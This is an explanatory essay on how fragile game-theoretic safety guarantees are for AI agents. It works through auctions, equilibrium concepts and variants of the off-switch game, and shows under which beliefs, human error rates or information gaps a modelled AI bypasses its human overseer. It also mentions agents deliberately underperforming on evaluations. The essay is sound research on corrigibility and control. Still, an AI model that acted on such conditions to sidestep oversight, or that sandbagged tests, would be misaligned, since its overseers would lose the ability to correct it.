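# How Fragile Are Game-Theoretic Safety Guarantees for AI Agents?

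## What does a game-theoretic safety guarantee promise, and what does it assume?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A *game* consists of the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A *strategy* is a player's plan for every situation they might face. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

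In mechanism design, a branch of economics, the designer starts with the outcome she wants and works backward, looking for rules under which self-interested players will bring it about. These rules, called a *mechanism*, determine outcomes and rewards based on what the players report or do. Auctions, voting systems and pay contracts are all mechanisms.

The method appeals to AI safety researchers because nobody can yet reliably determine an AI system's aims from its inner workings. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) compares this to auctions, which raise money even though auctioneers cannot read bidders' brains. It treats AI agents as things that respond to incentives, whatever goes on inside them. Such work aims at a *guarantee*, a theorem that a desired behaviour, such as telling the truth or accepting a shutdown, is optimal or an equilibrium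 if stated assumptions hold.

### The parts of a guarantee

A player's private information is its *type*. For a bidder in an auction, the type may be a single number, the most she would pay. For an AI agent, Bergemann and colleagues include the actions it can carry out, its preferences, its beliefs about the world, and the further information it will receive before it acts. Where several agents interact, the type also includes each agent's beliefs about the others, its beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before it receives its private information.

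A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if it is an equilibrium for agents to report truthfully and obey any instructions they receive. Both requirements matter for AI agents, which first reveal something about themselves (in a safety evaluation, for example) and then act. An agent might understate its abilities, receive the instructions meant for a weaker system, and then disobey them. Bergemann and colleagues require a mechanism to deter this double deviation, as well as misreporting alone and disobedience alone.

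Most guarantees then come down to one inequality:

expected payoff from the safe behaviour ≥ expected payoff from any other available behaviour

The agent's own beliefs supply the probabilities behind the word "expected". In game theorists' terms, safe behaviour is a best reply.

A simple case from the same paper illustrates the inequality. An AI agent chooses a number *a*, such as how much of a budget to spend. The right number, θ, depends on circumstances that the agent sees and its user does not. The user loses (*a* − θ)². The agent has a bias *b* and loses (*a* − θ − *b*)², so left alone it picks θ + *b*. The designer then adds a reward of −2*ba*, which penalises each unit spent if the agent is biased toward overspending. The agent now maximises −(*a* − θ − *b*)² − 2*ba*, which equals −(*a* − θ)² plus terms that do not contain *a*. Its best choice is therefore θ, so the designer gets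 the result the user wants without removing the bias or learning θ.

### Five assumptions

The result is only as good as the description of the agent and its situation, and five parts of that description deserve separate tests.

One assumption concerns the shape of distributions. Carroll (2018), in *Design for Weakly Structured Environments*, remarks that economic theory is full of convenient forms, such as normally distributed (bell-curve) states of the world observed with normally distributed noise. The shape can determine what an overseer ought to do. Suppose an overseer who shares the user's aims can either let the biased agent act or impose a fixed default. If θ is uniform between 0 and 1, so that all values in that range are equally likely, the default of ½ gives an average loss of 1/12. The overseer should then let the agent act whenever its bias is below √(1/12), about 0.29. If θ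 is in fact uniform between 0.25 and 0.75, the cut-off falls to about 0.14, and an overseer using the old one will approve some agents that do more harm than the default.

Another assumption is the *common prior*, which means that all agents start from the same prior and differ only in what they have since learned. Brooks and Du (2021), in *Tutorial on Robust Auction Design*, call it "somewhat controversial" but credit it with making models tractable and letting the analyst judge everyone's welfare, including the designer's, from a single viewpoint. Neither advantage is evidence that an AI model and its user share a prior. The single-agent framework of Bergemann and colleagues requires only that the designer and the agent agree on which states of the world are possible. They may disagree about how likely each state is.

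Rational play is the assumption that each agent chooses the action that best serves its preferences, given its beliefs. Whether this holds for an AI system depends partly on whether the system has stable preferences at all. Bergemann and colleagues allow that "preferences" may be only shorthand for coherent behaviour, and they note that the preferences researchers measure can depend on the prompt. Many of these games include human players, who make mistakes too.

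A guarantee also depends on assumptions about what each side knows. In the budget example, the agent sees θ perfectly and the designer knows *b*. The best-known guarantee in the field comes from the off-switch game, in which an AI defers to its user because the user knows something the AI does not.

The last assumption is that the model includes every action the agent can take. The inequality compares safe behaviour only with the alternatives in the model, so the agent may prefer an action the designer left out. Evaluations are a limited check on this assumption because they set only a lower bound on what an agent can do, and a capable agent can deliberately underperform.

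### Two auctions

A small auction shows how much can depend on beliefs. Two bidders want one object. Each knows her own value for it, and the two values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each submits a sealed bid, and the higher bid wins.

In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid. She gains nothing if she wins by bidding her full value, so each bidder bids less than her value and must guess how far below their values the others will bid. *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) shows that with *N* bidders, whose values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each bids (*N* − 1)/*N* of her value in equilibrium. With two bidders, this is half. If the rival bids half her value, her bids are uniform between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of *x* in that range wins with probability 2*x*. A bidder with value *v* then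 expects to gain 2*x*(*v* − *x*), which is largest at *x* = *v*/2, so her best reply is also to bid half her value. This calculation assumes both the uniform distribution and the rival's strategy, so it does not justify bidding half if either is different.

In Vickrey's alternative, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid therefore determines whether she wins but not what she pays. If she bids above her value, the only extra auctions she wins are those where the price exceeds that value, and if she bids below it, the only extra auctions she loses are those she would have been glad to win. Bidding her value is best whatever the rival does, so she doesn't need to form any beliefs about the rival.

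Now suppose a bidder values the object at 0.8 and her rival, contrary to the model, always bids 0.45. It makes no difference to her whether the rival is a crude program or a bidder who always values the object at 0.9 and follows the half-value rule.

| Gain to a bidder with value 0.8 | Rival as the model assumes | Rival always bids 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, bid 0.40 | 0.32 on average | 0 |
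| Second-price auction, bid 0.80 | 0.32 on average | 0.35 |

The two auctions are worth exactly the same to her while the assumptions hold. When the assumptions fail, her equilibrium bid of 0.40 in the first-price auction loses every time, although a bid just above 0.45 would have earned her nearly 0.35. In the second-price auction, she earns 0.35 without needing to know that the assumptions have failed.

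### The ladder of equilibrium concepts

The half-value rule is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each agent's strategy is best given its beliefs about the others. Truth-telling meets this standard if each agent does at least as well on average by telling the truth as by lying, with the average weighted by the agent's beliefs. Under different beliefs, lying can give the better average.

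An *ex post equilibrium* is a stricter requirement, under which each agent's strategy must stay best even once everyone's types are known, as long as the others follow theirs. The inequality must now hold for every combination of types separately, so it also holds for any weighted average over them. Each agent's strategy therefore stays best whatever the agent believes about the others' types, provided it believes they are following their strategies.

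A *dominant strategy* removes that assumption too, because it is best whatever the others do. The standard example is bidding one's value in a second-price auction. Brooks and Du explain that when each agent's payoff depends only on its own type and the outcome, truth-telling is dominant exactly when it is ex post optimal. This is because other agents' types then matter only through their reports, and any report they might make is the honest report of some type.

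Honesty can be an ex post equilibrium without being a dominant strategy when one agent's information affects another's payoff. Suppose two agents compete for an object that is worth an agent's own signal plus half the other's. The higher report wins, and the winner pays 1.5 times the loser's report. An agent with signal 0.6 facing an honest rival with signal 0.2 wins something worth 0.7 for a price of 0.3. Honesty is each agent's best response to an honest rival, whatever their signals, so it is an ex post equilibrium. But if the rival exaggerates and reports 0.5, the honest agent still wins and now pays 0.75 for something worth 0.7. It would have done better by reporting less than 0.5 and losing, so honesty is not a dominant strategy. This case is more realistic for AI agents that pool evidence, and in it each agent's incentive to be honest depends on the others being honest.

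Fewer mechanisms satisfy each stronger guarantee, and a central question in robust mechanism design is how much a designer must give up for the extra safety. Even the strongest guarantee still depends on some assumptions. Vickrey's analysis, for example, set aside collusion and side payments. Two bidders can defeat a second-price auction by agreeing beforehand that one of them will bid zero, even though neither has a mistaken belief.

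### Graceful and abrupt failure

No assumption holds exactly, so in practice it matters how much loss a small error causes. A guarantee *fails gracefully* if a small error in an assumption causes little loss, and *fails abruptly* if such an error removes or reverses the incentive. In the budget example, the guarantee fails gracefully when the designer misestimates the bias *b*. If the estimate is off by 0.1, the agent misses θ by 0.1 and the user loses 0.01.

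*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a short proof of a general bound on how much an agent can lose by acting on a mistaken belief. If payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that plays a best reply to its belief loses at most 2*d* compared with the best it could have done. Here *d* is the largest gap between the probability the agent assigns to any event and the event's true probability. The bound is 2*d* because the agent may overrate its chosen action by up to *d* and underrate the best alternative by up to *d*.

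Suppose the rival in the first-price auction follows the half-value rule nine times in ten and otherwise bids 0.45. The bidder who sticks to 0.40 gains 0.288 on average, while a bid just above 0.45 would gain her almost 0.319. She therefore loses about 0.03 by sticking to 0.40, well below the 0.2 that the bound allows.

This is reassuring about the agent's payoff but much less so about its behaviour. The same arithmetic shows that if safe behaviour beats an alternative by a margin *m* under the assumed beliefs, it still wins under the true ones as long as *d* is less than *m*/2. When the margin is thin, a small error can reverse the choice. Under the model's assumptions, a bid of 0.40 beats one just above 0.45 by only 0.005, and the ranking flips once the rival bids 0.45 about 1.4 per cent of the time. The choice makes little difference to the bidder's payoff, but if the options were "accept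 shutdown" and "resist", it could matter a great deal to everyone else. A designer should therefore check the size of the margin as well as whether the inequality holds.

Some guarantees break if there is any error at all. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) describes one for a buyer and a seller who can both see whether a product is good, though no court can. The parties want to trade a good product, worth 60 to the buyer, at 30, and a bad one, worth 40, at 20. The buyer reports the quality. If he reports "bad", the seller may challenge, and the buyer then pays a large fine and gets an offer to buy at 55. A buyer who knows the product is worth 60 will accept, so the seller gains by challenging a lie, and the threat of a challenge gives the buyer a reason to report truthfully.

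Now suppose each side has a tiny chance ε of misjudging the quality. A seller who sees a good product and hears "bad" from a buyer she expects to be honest must conclude that one of them has made a mistake. If good and bad products are equally common and the mistakes are independent, each of them is equally likely to be wrong, however small ε is. If the buyer reasons the same way after a challenge, he will value the product at 50 and refuse to pay 55. The seller therefore has little reason to challenge, and without that threat the buyer has little reason to tell the truth. Carroll credits this discovery to Philippe Aghion and colleagues.

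Small errors about preferences can be just as destructive. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two AI agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the lower of the two qualities, and people care only about how good it is. The agents care about that too, but whichever chose the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4, split equally in a tie. From any tie above zero, an agent that goes one step lower loses 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus. The only equilibrium is therefore zero for both, the worst possible outcome for people. This remains true if the scale extends to 1,000, even though the bonus is then tiny compared with the quality lost. Without the bonus, both agents choosing top quality would be an equilibrium.

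*Epistemic Traps* (2026) reports the same kind of break for agents with a *misspecified model*, one that gives no weight to the truth. Its theorems show that alignment is a discrete phase, which an agent is either in or out of, so raising the reward for good behaviour may not steadily improve alignment.

### Wilson's complaint and the AI Security Institute's question

The buyer and seller failed because they lacked *common knowledge* of the quality. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. When ε is small, each side is nearly certain of the quality, but the higher levels of knowing what the other side knows still fail.

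In *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* (1987), the economist Robert Wilson argued that game theory does well at working out the consequences of trading rules that everyone really does know. He found it deficient where it treats other things as common knowledge, such as one agent's probabilities about another's preferences or information. He wrote, "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality." Economists call this the Wilson doctrine. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) turns it into a procedure of making the common-knowledge assumptions explicit, weakening them, and checking which results still hold.

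The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that funds alignment research, now asks for the same treatment of safety proposals. Its research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, calls for work on how robust they are to "different equilibrium concepts or modelling assumptions". The institute asks under what assumptions debate between AI systems stops producing honest answers, and whether safety mechanisms still work when agents take actions the designers did not foresee. Its best guess about the rationality of powerful systems combines extrapolation from current models with the optimal play of agents that have unlimited or limited computing power. It asks whether behavioural economics or another approach would predict something meaningfully different. The institute also funded the framework of Bergemann, Koh and Morris, who leave robustness to unknown actions and information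 for future work.

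## Does the off-switch guarantee depend on a bell-curve belief?

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a single decision by a machine that a person can turn off. They were responding to an old worry. A machine cannot pursue any goal once it is off, so a capable machine seems to have a reason to disable its off switch. They ask whether this still holds for a machine whose only goal is to serve a person and which is unsure what that person wants.

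The players are a robot and a human. The robot has an action in mind that is worth *U* to the human. She knows *U*, but she cannot describe her preferences well enough for the robot to know it too. The robot has only a *belief*, a probability distribution over the values that *U* might take. It moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields *U*;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
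- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it, yielding *U*, or presses the off switch, yielding 0.

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, so both receive the same payoff. The third option is *deferring*. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected payoff from deferring minus that from the better of the other two options.

Deferring can be better for the robot than acting or switching itself off only because the human's choice depends on *U*. Suppose instead that lightning might trip the switch, so the action goes ahead with probability *p* whether it is good or bad. Deferring is then worth *p* times the average of *U*, which is never more than the better of the other two options.

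### A rational human

The argument below relies mostly on two quantities. The expected gain *G* is the average of *U* with every negative value counted as zero. The expected loss *L* is the average of −*U* with every positive value of *U* counted as zero. If the action is worth +2 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2, then *G* = 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and *L* = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The mean of *U* is always *G* − *L*, which is 1 in this example.

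A rational human allows the action when *U* is at least zero and otherwise presses the switch. The robot's options are then worth:

- acting: *G* − *L*
- switching off: 0
- deferring: *G*

Deferring beats acting by *L* and beats switching off by *G*, so Δ is the smaller of *L* and *G*. Neither can be negative, which proves Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues: a robot facing a rational human never does worse by deferring, and it does strictly better if it gives some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative.

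The proof does not require the belief to have a particular shape, because deferring to a rational human gives the best available result whatever the value of *U*. It yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when *U* is negative. Deferring is therefore part of an ex post equilibrium, meaning that deferring would still be optimal if the robot learned *U*. The averages do have to exist, which rules out beliefs with extremely heavy tails.

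The robot's incentive to defer can still be very small. If it is 99 per cent sure the action is worth 1, and otherwise expects it to be worth −1, it gains only 0.01 by deferring. If asking lowers its payoff by more than that, the robot acts without asking. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove the limiting case, in which a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human, when communicating lowers its payoff. They advise anyone who values the off switch not to penalise the robot for messages.

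### A fallible human and a Gaussian belief

People do not always press the right button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Their model of a fallible human is noisily rational. She allows the action with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

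where β measures how error-prone she is. She allows an action worth β about 73 per cent of the time and an action worth 5β about 99.3 per cent of the time. As β shrinks toward zero she becomes rational, and as it grows she approaches a coin flip.

A robot that is certain of *U* has no reason to defer to such a person, who can only get wrong what the robot already has right. For a robot that is uncertain, the paper assumes a Gaussian belief with mean μ and variance σ² and derives Theorem 2:

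Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here E is the average over the robot's belief, and π′ is the slope of the human's policy, or how quickly her willingness to allow the action rises with its value. *C* is the event that she corrects the robot by overruling its best guess. She does this by pressing the switch if μ is positive, and by letting the action go ahead if μ is negative.

The first term is the benefit of having corrections respond to *U*. The second is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. The robot defers when the benefit is larger than the loss. Increasing σ² therefore seems to be a simple way for designers to encourage deference, since σ² multiplies the benefit and does not appear in the loss.

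### The step that needs the bell curve

Most of the proof works for any belief. Take the case where μ is positive, so that acting is the best alternative to deferring. A robot that defers expects E[*U*π(*U*)], and one that acts expects μ. Splitting *U* into μ and its deviation from μ gives

Δ = E[(*U* − μ)π(*U*)] − μ × Pr(*C*)

The first term is the covariance between the action's value and the human's permission, which measures how strongly the two rise together. The same expression holds for negative μ, with |μ| in place of μ. Nothing so far requires the belief to be a bell curve.

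The Gaussian comes in when σ² times the average slope replaces the covariance. A Gaussian density *p* has the special property that (*u* − μ)*p*(*u*) = −σ²*p*′(*u*). Putting this into the integral for the covariance and integrating by parts moves the derivative from *p* to π:

∫(*u* − μ)*p*(*u*)π(*u*) d*u* = −σ² ∫*p*′(*u*)π(*u*) d*u* = σ² ∫*p*(*u*)π′(*u*) d*u*

This identity is Stein's lemma. Ross (2011), in *Fundamentals of Stein's method*, proves the lemma and its converse, which is that any distribution satisfying the identity for all suitable functions must be Gaussian. So for any non-Gaussian belief, the formula in Theorem 2 gives the wrong answer for some human policy.

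For many other smooth beliefs, a weight that varies with *U*, called the Stein kernel, replaces the constant σ². In *Distances between nested densities*, Ley, Reinert and Swan (2015) use this kernel to compare probability distributions and note that it is constant only for the Gaussian. Its average is still the variance, but deference depends on its value where the human's policy is steep, which for a fairly reliable human is near *U* = 0.

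To see the size of the resulting error, suppose the belief about *U* is uniform between about −2.46 and 4.46, with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The variance is 4, but the weight at *U* = 0 is 5.5. With a rational human, whose policy jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, the true incentive to defer is 0.44. The formula with σ² = 4 gives half that, 0.22.

### Other beliefs and other errors

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop the Gaussian belief and the particular error curve, neither of which they consider a natural assumption. They model a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences, since choosing the worse of two options is the same as maximising the negative of one's utility. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and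 Zaffalon (2025) object that a person who minimises her own utility is unrealistic. The objection is fair as psychology but does not affect the robot's calculation, because a wrong choice between two options has the same result whatever caused it.

In the resulting theorem, the robot's decision depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's reliability in each of those two cases. Let *q*₊ be the probability that she blocks a good action and *q*₋ the probability that she allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth

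(1 − *q*₊)*G* − *q*₋*L*

Acting is worth *G* − *L*, so deferring is better when *q*₊*G* < (1 − *q*₋)*L*.

When the robot's mean is positive, only mistaken shutdowns give it a reason to bypass the human. If she never blocks a good action, *q*₊ is zero, and the robot prefers deferring to acting as long as she stops some bad actions, however many she lets through.

Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering arbitrary errors, but the five numbers are enough only if the chance of a mistake does not also depend on how much is at stake. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 9, and the human blocks half of the actions worth 1 and none of those worth 9. Her reliability is 75 per cent and the average value is 5, which would make deferring worth 3.75. Deferring is actually worth 4.75, because she blocks only actions worth 1. A noisily rational human also makes more mistakes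 when less is at stake. We can fix this by weighting each error by the value it loses, or by computing E[*U*π(*U*)] directly, which works for any belief and any policy.

The case of a fixed error rate is simple enough to solve completely. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *q* whatever *U* is, deferring is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*. This exceeds *G* − *L* when *qG* < (1 − *q*)*L*, or

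*q* < *L* / (*G* + *L*)

When the mean is positive, acting is better than switching off, so this is the only condition the robot has to check. When the mean is negative, switching off is the best alternative and the threshold becomes *G*/(*G* + *L*). Each threshold is at most one half in the case where it applies, because a human who is wrong more than half the time is less accurate than a coin flip.

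### Three beliefs with the same mean and variance

The three beliefs below all have mean 1 and standard deviation 2, so anyone who looked only at μ and σ² would treat them alike.

| Robot's belief about *U* | Expected gain *G* | Expected loss *L* | Robot defers if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.396 | 0.396 | 22% |
| −3 with probability 0.2, otherwise +2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 27% |
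| +5 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

If the human errs a quarter of the time, deferring under the second belief is worth 0.75 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.05, slightly more than the 1 from acting, so the robot defers. Deferring is worth about 0.95 under the Gaussian belief and 0.75 under the third, so in both cases the robot bypasses her.

That third belief also satisfies Theorem 1, but only just, because the robot is indifferent between acting and deferring when the human is perfectly rational. If there is any chance she will make a mistake, the robot strictly prefers to act. Under the other two beliefs, the guarantee still holds with a fair amount of human error.

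The robot with the third belief is behaving sensibly given what it believes. It thinks the action might be very good and cannot be bad, so the off switch could only stop something harmless by mistake. But if the action could in fact do serious harm, the robot's model is misspecified, and the off switch is useless in the situation it was built for.

Benavoli and colleagues let the robot learn the human's utility function from her choices between pairs of options. The correct belief is then skewed rather than Gaussian, but they replace it with a Gaussian approximation to derive formulas. To test the effect, they ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. Two Gaussian approximations led to much the same decisions as the skewed belief. A robot that used a single best estimate, with no uncertainty, never deferred.

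This is good evidence that mild skew does little harm. It is weaker evidence about lopsided beliefs like the third one, because the simulated utility functions came from a Gaussian model that the robot shared. In the earlier of their two papers, Benavoli and colleagues treated the prior as common knowledge but admitted that this is unlikely in real applications. They left the effect of other priors for future work.

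### Does more variance mean more deference?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a more uncertain agent has a stronger incentive to preserve its off switch. This is correct for a Gaussian belief and a rational human, since widening the bell curve increases both *G* and *L*, but it is false as a general statement about variance. Suppose a robot expects +101 with probability 1/101 and 0 otherwise, so that its belief has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10. This robot tolerates no human error, whereas one with a Gaussian belief with the same mean and a standard deviation of only 1 tolerates an error rate of about 7 per cent.

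A different measure of spread does work for any belief when the error rate is fixed. Since *G* − *L* is the mean and *G* + *L* is the average size of *U* with its sign ignored, the threshold for either sign of the mean can be written as

½ × (1 − |mean of *U*| / average of |*U*|)

With the mean held fixed, the robot's tolerance for error therefore rises with the average of |*U*|, regardless of the variance. Moving probability outward from where it already lies, without changing the mean, never lowers this average, so it never makes the robot less tolerant. It raises the tolerance only if it increases the expected loss, which is the harm the robot's action might do, weighted by its probability. Making the best case rarer but better, for example, leaves the tolerance unchanged because the expected loss stays the same.

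Even this weaker rule can fail when the human is noisily rational, including when the robot's belief is Gaussian. For example, with β = 1 and a mean of 5, the robot is confident that its action is good.

| Standard deviation of the Gaussian belief | Incentive to defer, Δ |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.033 |
| 1 | −0.043 |
| 2 | −0.060 |
| 3 | −0.016 |
| 4 | +0.123 |

Extra uncertainty at first makes deferring less attractive because it adds cases in which the action is worth only 2 or 3, and the human blocks those more often than she blocks an action worth 5. Her corrections outweigh her mistakes only when the belief is much wider and includes enough harmful cases. In Theorem 2, σ² appears explicitly in only one term, but changing it also changes the average slope and the probability of correction, so that term alone doesn't show its full effect.

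Theorem 1, the threshold formula, and the finding that a robot with no uncertainty will not defer to a fallible human thus hold for every belief with finite averages. The formula in Theorem 2 is specific to Gaussian beliefs, and even for those the advice to add variance is unreliable. All of these results assume that the human knows *U*. If the robot has information she lacks, it may have reason to bypass her even if she is rational.

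### The cost of too much uncertainty

A designer might try to improve safety by making the robot far more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this using the case of a designer who builds a robot for customers she has not met. The value of the robot's action varies across customers according to a Gaussian distribution, and each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of the action's value to her. The designer can raise the robot's uncertainty by making it treat these estimates as noisier than they are.

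The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian belief, which follows from the customers' true distribution and the true noise. More uncertainty than that strengthened the incentive to defer but reduced the value the robot produced. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that knows little about the customer's preferences is also bad at choosing which action to propose. The paper concludes that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

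In the earlier Gaussian example, suppose the correct belief has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and the human errs 30 per cent of the time. The robot defers only if the error rate is at most 22 per cent, so it acts on its own, and the average payoff is 1. If the designer doubles the standard deviation to 4, the robot tolerates an error rate of up to 35 per cent, so it defers. The human's average payoff then falls to about 0.86, a loss of 14 per cent. That loss may be reasonable if the designer has other doubts about the robot's belief, but the game assumes the correct belief is known, so within the game the loss brings no benefit.

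## Will an AI still defer when people err or know less than it does?

The robot in the off-switch game defers because the human's answer gives it useful information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem to an older result about the value of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that this comparison hides several strong assumptions.

### The value of information

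The older result is Good's theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. An agent must pick one of several actions. It can pick now, or it can first learn which of several possible pieces of evidence is true. The theorem states that

average, over the possible evidence, of the best expected payoff given that evidence ≥ best expected payoff now

The proof relies on the action that looks best now still being available after the evidence arrives. Averaged over everything the agent might learn, sticking with that action is worth the same as taking it now. Switching when the evidence favours another action can only add to that value.

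The theorem assumes that gathering the evidence does not itself reduce the agent's payoff or change its options or goals. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected payoff and is certain that it will update by *conditionalization*, the standard Bayesian rule for revising probabilities.

Neth points out that some reasonable agents don't meet these conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse free evidence, because evidence is sometimes misleading. An agent may also refuse it if it dislikes ambiguity and works with ranges of probability instead of single numbers, or if it doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth expects advanced systems to have such doubts, since exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction.

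These exceptions weaken the off-switch game's result less than they weaken Good's theorem. If the human is rational and her answer takes effect automatically, deferring yields the better of *U* and 0 whatever *U* is. Deferring is then never worse than acting, however averse the robot is to risk or ambiguity, and how the robot updates doesn't matter because the human makes the decision. The exceptions matter when the robot hears the answer and then decides for itself, or when the answer may be wrong. Neth acknowledges that much depends on whether the answer takes effect automatically.

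Risk aversion can even make a robot more willing to defer. The earlier action is worth +2 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2, so its expected payoff is 1. A risk-averse robot might value a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. It would then value acting at −3 + 5 × 0.8² = 0.2. This robot would defer to a human who errs up to 33 per cent of the time, while one that maximises expected payoff would stop deferring at 27 per cent.

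### A wrong answer

Neth's other argument keeps every condition of Good's theorem but drops the assumption that the answer reveals what the human wants. In the example, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is uniformly distributed between −10 and 90, so it is 90 per cent sure she would like it. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

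Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whichever answer is right. Deferring is then worth

(1 − ε) × 40.5 − ε × 0.5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent, which agrees with the threshold formula for a fixed error rate. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. A lower error rate doesn't remove the problem, because a more confident Rob would have a lower threshold.

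Good's theorem still holds, so Rob never does worse on average by listening to Alice. But deferring also means giving up the option of ignoring her answer. If ε is 2 per cent and Alice says no, there is still a 15.5 per cent chance that she wants the hotel. She would gain 45 on average if she wants it and lose 5 if she doesn't, so booking has an expected value of about 2.8, and Rob would book despite her refusal.

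Neth grants that doing so may be acceptable if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. The failure has little effect on Alice's expected payoff, since deferring at a 2 per cent error rate would lower it by only 0.32, but her control over Rob disappears abruptly at the threshold.

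A robot can apply the threshold only if it knows how often the human errs, and Benavoli and colleagues assume that it does. They model the off-switch problem as a *signalling game*, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other. The human's choices are the message, and the robot learns from them what she values. Both players already know how noisy those choices are. As in the original game, a robot defers to a fallible human only if it is uncertain about her preferences, but uncertainty alone isn't enough.

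The way designers collect those choices can make her look less reliable than she is. Developers commonly train language models on human choices between two answers, and Benavoli and colleagues note that people usually have to pick one even when they find the two incomparable. They may then choose at random and later reverse the choice. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot will interpret this as bounded rationality, a limit on how well she reasons. In the hotel case, an apparent error rate of 2 per cent would be enough to stop the robot deferring, even if every "error" came from a question with no right answer. Letting people say that they cannot compare the options removes this source of apparent error.

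### An AI that knows something the human does not

A human can give the best answer her information allows and still lack a fact that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the File Deletion Game. A human wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has written code that suits either version 1.0 ("legacy") or version 2.0 ("modern"), and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and both players receive the payoff below if the code runs and 0 if it doesn't.

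| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. On version 1.0 the human expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from letting the code run, so she stops it. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she allows it. The average payoff is 1.

The AI can do better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then yields an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Modern code yields an average of (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, where the 0 is the payoff when the human stops it on version 1.0. The overall average is 7/4, which Garber and colleagues prove is the best the pair can do. The improvement comes entirely from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would have stopped because she cannot see the code.

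Both players are rational here and want the same thing. The AI bypasses the human to increase her payoff. Garber and colleagues still see a reason for concern, because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about.

They also prove that if the AI knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, some optimal policy has it always defer. The same is true if the AI can tell her everything it has observed. In the File Deletion Game, one word from the AI about the type of code is enough. She then runs legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to 2.

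Garber and colleagues show that partial progress toward these conditions can fail to increase deference. In a second version of the game, the operating system is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask. She stops the code on 1.0 and 1.1, because running it would do harm on average across the two, and allows it on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI ran type A code without asking, the average would fall to 5/6, mainly because running it on version 1.1 loses 2.

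If she can now see the whole version number and the AI still always asks, she allows code on version 1.1, because the possible gain of 3 outweighs the possible loss of 2. The average payoff rises to 7/6. But asking about type A code no longer prevents the loss of 2, because she allows the code on version 1.1 anyway. Asking only stops type A code on version 1.0, where it would have been worth +1. The AI therefore runs type A code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. Better information has made the human better off, but the AI now defers to her less.

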